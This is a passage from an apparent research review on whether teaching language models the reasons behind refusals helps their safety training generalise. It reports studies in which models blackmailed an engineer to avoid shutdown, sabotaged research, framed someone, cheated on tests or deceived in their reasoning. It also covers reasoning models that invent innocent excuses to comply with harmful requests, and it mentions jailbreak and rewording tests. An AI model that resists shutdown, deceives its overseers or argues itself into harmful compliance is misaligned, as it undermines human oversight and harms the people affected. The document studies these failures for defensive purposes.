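A model that learns why a request should be refused might also refuse it under framings its training never covered. For example, a refusal can include the explanation that a forged sick note would deceive the school about who wrote it, which applies equally well when the note is part of a story. With a bare refusal, the model isn't shown which part of the request was the reason for it.

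Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have tested versions of this idea. Much of their evidence is about other behavior, such as whether an agent resorts to blackmail, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether a model refuses a reworded harmful request.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to train its o-series reasoning models (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). Developers had previously used written safety rules mainly to label answers, so a model had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the rules and reason about them before it answers.

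The process starts with a kind of supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI later reused for safe completions. A model writes examples with the relevant rules in its prompt, a judge model that also has the rules scores them, and the developers keep only the examples that score well. They delete the rules from the prompts before training, so the model has to learn them.

Reinforcement learning follows, with a safety reward based on a judge's scoring of each answer against written rules rather than on human comparisons. The judge doesn't receive the reasoning, so training is less likely to make the reasoning look good without improving the answer.

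Guan and colleagues also tested refusal under reframing, using inputs unlike the training data. A version of the model whose safety training used only unencoded English prompts still did well on encoded prompts and on prompts in other languages.

Knowledge of the rules may not account for all of the protection. A reasoning model can translate or decode a request before deciding what to do, which gives it a plain version to judge. A model that answers immediately can't do this, whatever its training. The protection also has limits, since later studies found jailbreaks that exploit a model's reasoning even after this kind of safety training, as Yong and Bach (2026) point out in *Self-Jailbreaking*.

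### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic compared training on behaviour with and without explanations more directly, though not for refusals. In 2025, it found that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models.

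They attribute the misconduct largely to a gap in safety training. Most of the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful and harmless was ordinary RLHF chat data with no tool use. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. Mismatched generalisation predicts this kind of failure, though here the task changed rather than the wording.

Their main score was the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how this score changed when they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples.

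| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because training on about 10,000 examples, each showing an assistant declining to do wrong in a situation much like the test, removed less than a third of the misconduct. Selecting examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

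For the third row, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and act openly within established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it more often discussed its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the opportunity. This discussion appeared in the reply itself, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

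In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI has nothing to gain from acting badly. In one example, a person who protects a power grid wants automated defences to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a new limit, explains why that decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to make approval faster. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the test, even though the conversations look very different from it. The study's introduction gives the resulting misconduct rate as zero, but its detailed comparisons imply about 1%.

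In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate after training on the advice was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all. This shows that the quality of the answers mattered, but rewriting could have improved the explanations, the advice or both, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement. A cleaner experiment would keep the same advice and remove only the explanations.

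To see whether the improvement went beyond these scenarios, the researchers ran an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misconduct. Training on temptations similar to the test did not reduce misconduct on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

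As with the models that Wang and colleagues trained on several framings, a test close to the training data gave too favourable a picture.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model expects of an AI before it learns to chat. They trained base models on generated text that resembled ordinary pretraining material, including blog posts and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and fiction about AIs that behave well. Each model then went through the same general chat training.

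Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 22% in the table is a different measure, an average across three scenarios for the finished Claude Sonnet 4. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 of them reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

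The researchers propose that a model falls back on pretraining where its safety training has a gap. Pretraining data includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs, and a dramatic scenario can look like the start of such a story. A test of research sabotage supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its safety training applied to a character called Claude rather than to everything the model writes. A framing that gives the assistant another identity might weaken refusal for the same reason, though the study did not test this.

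After reinforcement learning for harmlessness, a model that had first learned from the documents still behaved better than one that had not. Anthropic reports a related result in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026): teaching a model the content of its specification improved how later alignment training generalised.

One of the experiments varied the context around harmful requests. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness mostly used harmful requests and jailbreak attempts with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the users' messages unchanged but added descriptions of irrelevant tools and longer system prompts, some of which described a situation in which helping would supposedly be acceptable. With these additions, misconduct in the three agent scenarios fell somewhat faster during training. The paper's introduction calls the reduction substantial, while the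 detailed results describe a small but significant improvement.

This kind of variety might make refusal less sensitive to framing. But the published result is for blackmail and similar conduct, and does not show whether the model became better at refusing the same harmful request in a context it had never encountered.

### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

Training may carry over widely even without teaching reasons. Earlier research found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way.

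The OpenAI researchers generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each had its own criteria for a good answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two models with the same amount of computing power. One used only OpenAI's standard data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded answers that met the written criteria, whereas RLHF bases its reward on human comparisons.

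The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines. The gain was smaller on realistic inputs. It averaged 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations based on real ChatGPT use or user reports, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37.

Another experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%.

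When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. With the original reward, seven did. Prompts that raise safety issues are therefore not enough without a reward that distinguishes a good answer from one that merely satisfies the user.

Few of these evaluations measure refusal of harmful requests. One, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks, but scores were close to the maximum throughout training, which left little room for improvement. Most of the others test honesty, cheating or the quality of health advice.

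The closest test of framing began health conversations with an instruction to play a character. When the instruction was to give bad medical advice, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful medical adviser raised both scores by about 0.09. So the training made that model harder to push towards bad behaviour without making it generally less responsive to context. But the scores measure answer quality, not refusals, and the harmful instruction doesn't test the effect of harmless context.

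The model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers looked only at prompts that both models answered, and the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. This doesn't fully rule out refusals as an explanation, because it leaves out the prompts the new model refused, which may be the ones it would have answered worst.

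### How often alignment training generalises

Despite these results, unfamiliar situations may remain a substantial problem for developers. Lindsey (2026), describing Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

He made this statement in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had used that study's methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so he can't have been referring only to the time before the company tried to teach reasons. His statement is a general judgement, though, not an experimental result with a measured success rate.

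The two accounts are easier to reconcile because Kutasov and colleagues also found training that generalised poorly, and they arrived at the advice data after trying many alternatives. They picked it partly because it did well in the three scenarios, so its score there probably overstates how well it works. The broader assessment is better evidence, though it also covers a limited set of situations.

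Training aimed at particular tests can also improve behavior beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tuned each method on several public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Tuning on several benchmarks may have ruled out fixes that suited only one.

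Lindsey raises another difficulty for methods that rely on written reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the model makes more of its decision outside the written text, a sound explanation is weaker evidence of why it refused, and training that improves the explanation may change the decision less.

### Excuses that the model invents

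Reasoning can also lead a model away from refusal. In the cases so far, the benign context came from the user, a retrieved document or an earlier exchange, but Yong and Bach found that a reasoning model can supply it by itself. For example, a model asked outright for a forged sick note might reason that forgery is wrong, then suggest, with no basis in the prompt, that the user may be a parent or may need the note for a school play, and write it.

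Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They studied nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had built these by further training chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Some used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, as with the s1.1 models and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while others used reinforcement learning or both methods. The study is therefore about how later training affects safety-trained models, regardless of which methods had made them safe.

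The researchers gave each model the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, undisguised. A judge scored the final answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and anything above 1 counted as a failure. The original chat models failed on fewer than 5% of the prompts, and the reasoning models failed on 60% to 95%. The threshold is low, because a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scores 2, but it was the same before and after the reasoning training.

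Invented excuses appeared in about 20% to 60% of the failures, depending on the model. GPT-5 identified the excuses, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 250 examples. Besides an innocent purpose, the models suggested that the question was hypothetical, that answering might do some good, or that the act might be legal somewhere. Many failures contained no such excuse, so those must have another cause.

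Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 examples used for s1.1 and found none of the phrases common in the excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", so the excuses did not come directly from the training examples. The models might instead have learned a general habit, useful in mathematics, of considering interpretations until one allows them to finish the task. That would be a case of competing objectives, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

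The models also still seemed able to identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of cases with an invented excuse, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT prompts, the three models with published results labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. The reasoning is better evidence than the classification test, which is weak because all the prompts were harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

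### What changes inside the model

To examine the decision more closely, Yong and Bach used two directions like those of Zhao and colleagues, one for how harmful a request seems and one for compliance. They computed both from the original Qwen2.5 7B chat model by giving it opposite instructions, such as to treat every request as harmful or to treat every request as harmless. The average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, as it was for Zhao and colleagues.

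Even before it started to reason, s1.1-7B scored much higher on the compliance direction than the original model did. The reasoning training had therefore made it more inclined to comply, and the excuses then made it still more inclined to. The table compares sentences that offer an excuse with replacements. To get each replacement, the researchers had the model write a new sentence at the same point until GPT-5 no longer found an excuse.

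| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

These are averages over 102 examples that the researchers labelled by hand. Everything before the sentence was identical, so the sentence caused the difference. The result is not very surprising, since the researchers selected the first group of sentences because they made the request seem innocent and the second because they didn't. They also don't report how often the replacement led to a refusal, which would show how much the excuses mattered to the final answer.

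Yong and Bach measured answers in two other experiments. In the first, they added the harm direction to the model's activations just after an excuse. The model refused more often, and stronger additions had a larger effect. In the second, they added excuses written by s1.1-7B to harmful prompts for ordinary chat models. Several of those models, including the one s1.1-7B was built from, then complied more often. An excuse can therefore weaken refusal whether a user supplies it or the model writes it. Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with GPT-OSS, in which inserted arguments changed the decision, is consistent with this.

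The evidence is less clear about how harmful the request seemed at the start. The harmful prompts scored as safe when the researchers computed the harm direction from the model's replies, but as very unsafe when they computed it from the prompts. Perceived harm fell after the excuses with either method, so the drop is more trustworthy than the starting level.

The excuse seems to weaken the harm signal rather than disconnect it from refusal. This would also explain an earlier finding, cited by Yong and Bach, that preventing reasoning models from thinking made them much safer. But in Fu and colleagues' test, greater reasoning effort made models safer when they had to infer a harmful aim from a long context. How a model has learned to use extra reasoning may matter more than the amount.

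### Fifty examples of safety reasoning

Yong and Bach tested a remedy close to deliberative alignment. They took 50 examples from STAR-1, a public collection in which a model receives a harmful request, recalls the relevant safety policy, reasons about how it applies and declines. They added these to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train s1.1-7B and repeated the supervised fine-tuning, starting from the original chat model. They did the same with a Llama 3 8B model. Neither run used reinforcement learning.

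The added examples used plain harmful requests, but the tests also included requests in other framings. The table shows the share of answers that the judge counted as harmful.

| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama reasoning model | With 50 safety examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests | 80% | 5% | 82% | 8% |
| Reworded requests | 89% | 17% | 89% | 17% |
| Mixed jailbreaks | 91% | 20% | 94% | 25% |

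This is a direct test of refusal under reframing, unlike most of the results from Anthropic and OpenAI in this area. Much of the improvement carried over to jailbreaks. For s1.1-7B, harmful answers fell by 75 points on plain requests and by 71 points on the mixed jailbreaks, which came from a different collection with thousands of tactics. But the model still gave harmful answers four times as often on those jailbreaks as on plain requests.

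More examples of the same kind did little to close that gap. Training the Llama model on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples instead of 50 lowered its failure rate on the mixed jailbreaks only from 25% to 21%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data needs to include adversarial prompts as well as plain ones. RECAP, a method that uses flawed reasoning in training, did better, failing on 0.3% of plain requests and 11% of the jailbreaks.

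After training on the 50 examples, s1.1-7B still invented an excuse in the reasoning of about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused anyway. Its compliance score had fallen, which suggests that the training reduced its general inclination to comply more than it improved its reasoning about users' intentions. Its accuracy in mathematics and science did not suffer. However, the study includes no test of harmless prompts that look suspicious, so the training could also have increased false refusals.

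The experiment also cannot establish that the reasons were what helped, because it has no version in which the same 50 requests come with bare refusals and no results for the original chat models on the reworded requests and jailbreaks. Kim and Kim's comparison of refusal styles comes closest to such a control, although it used small models that did not reason before answering. In that comparison, rationales helped mainly by reducing refusals of harmless requests, rather than by improving resistance to harder harmful ones.
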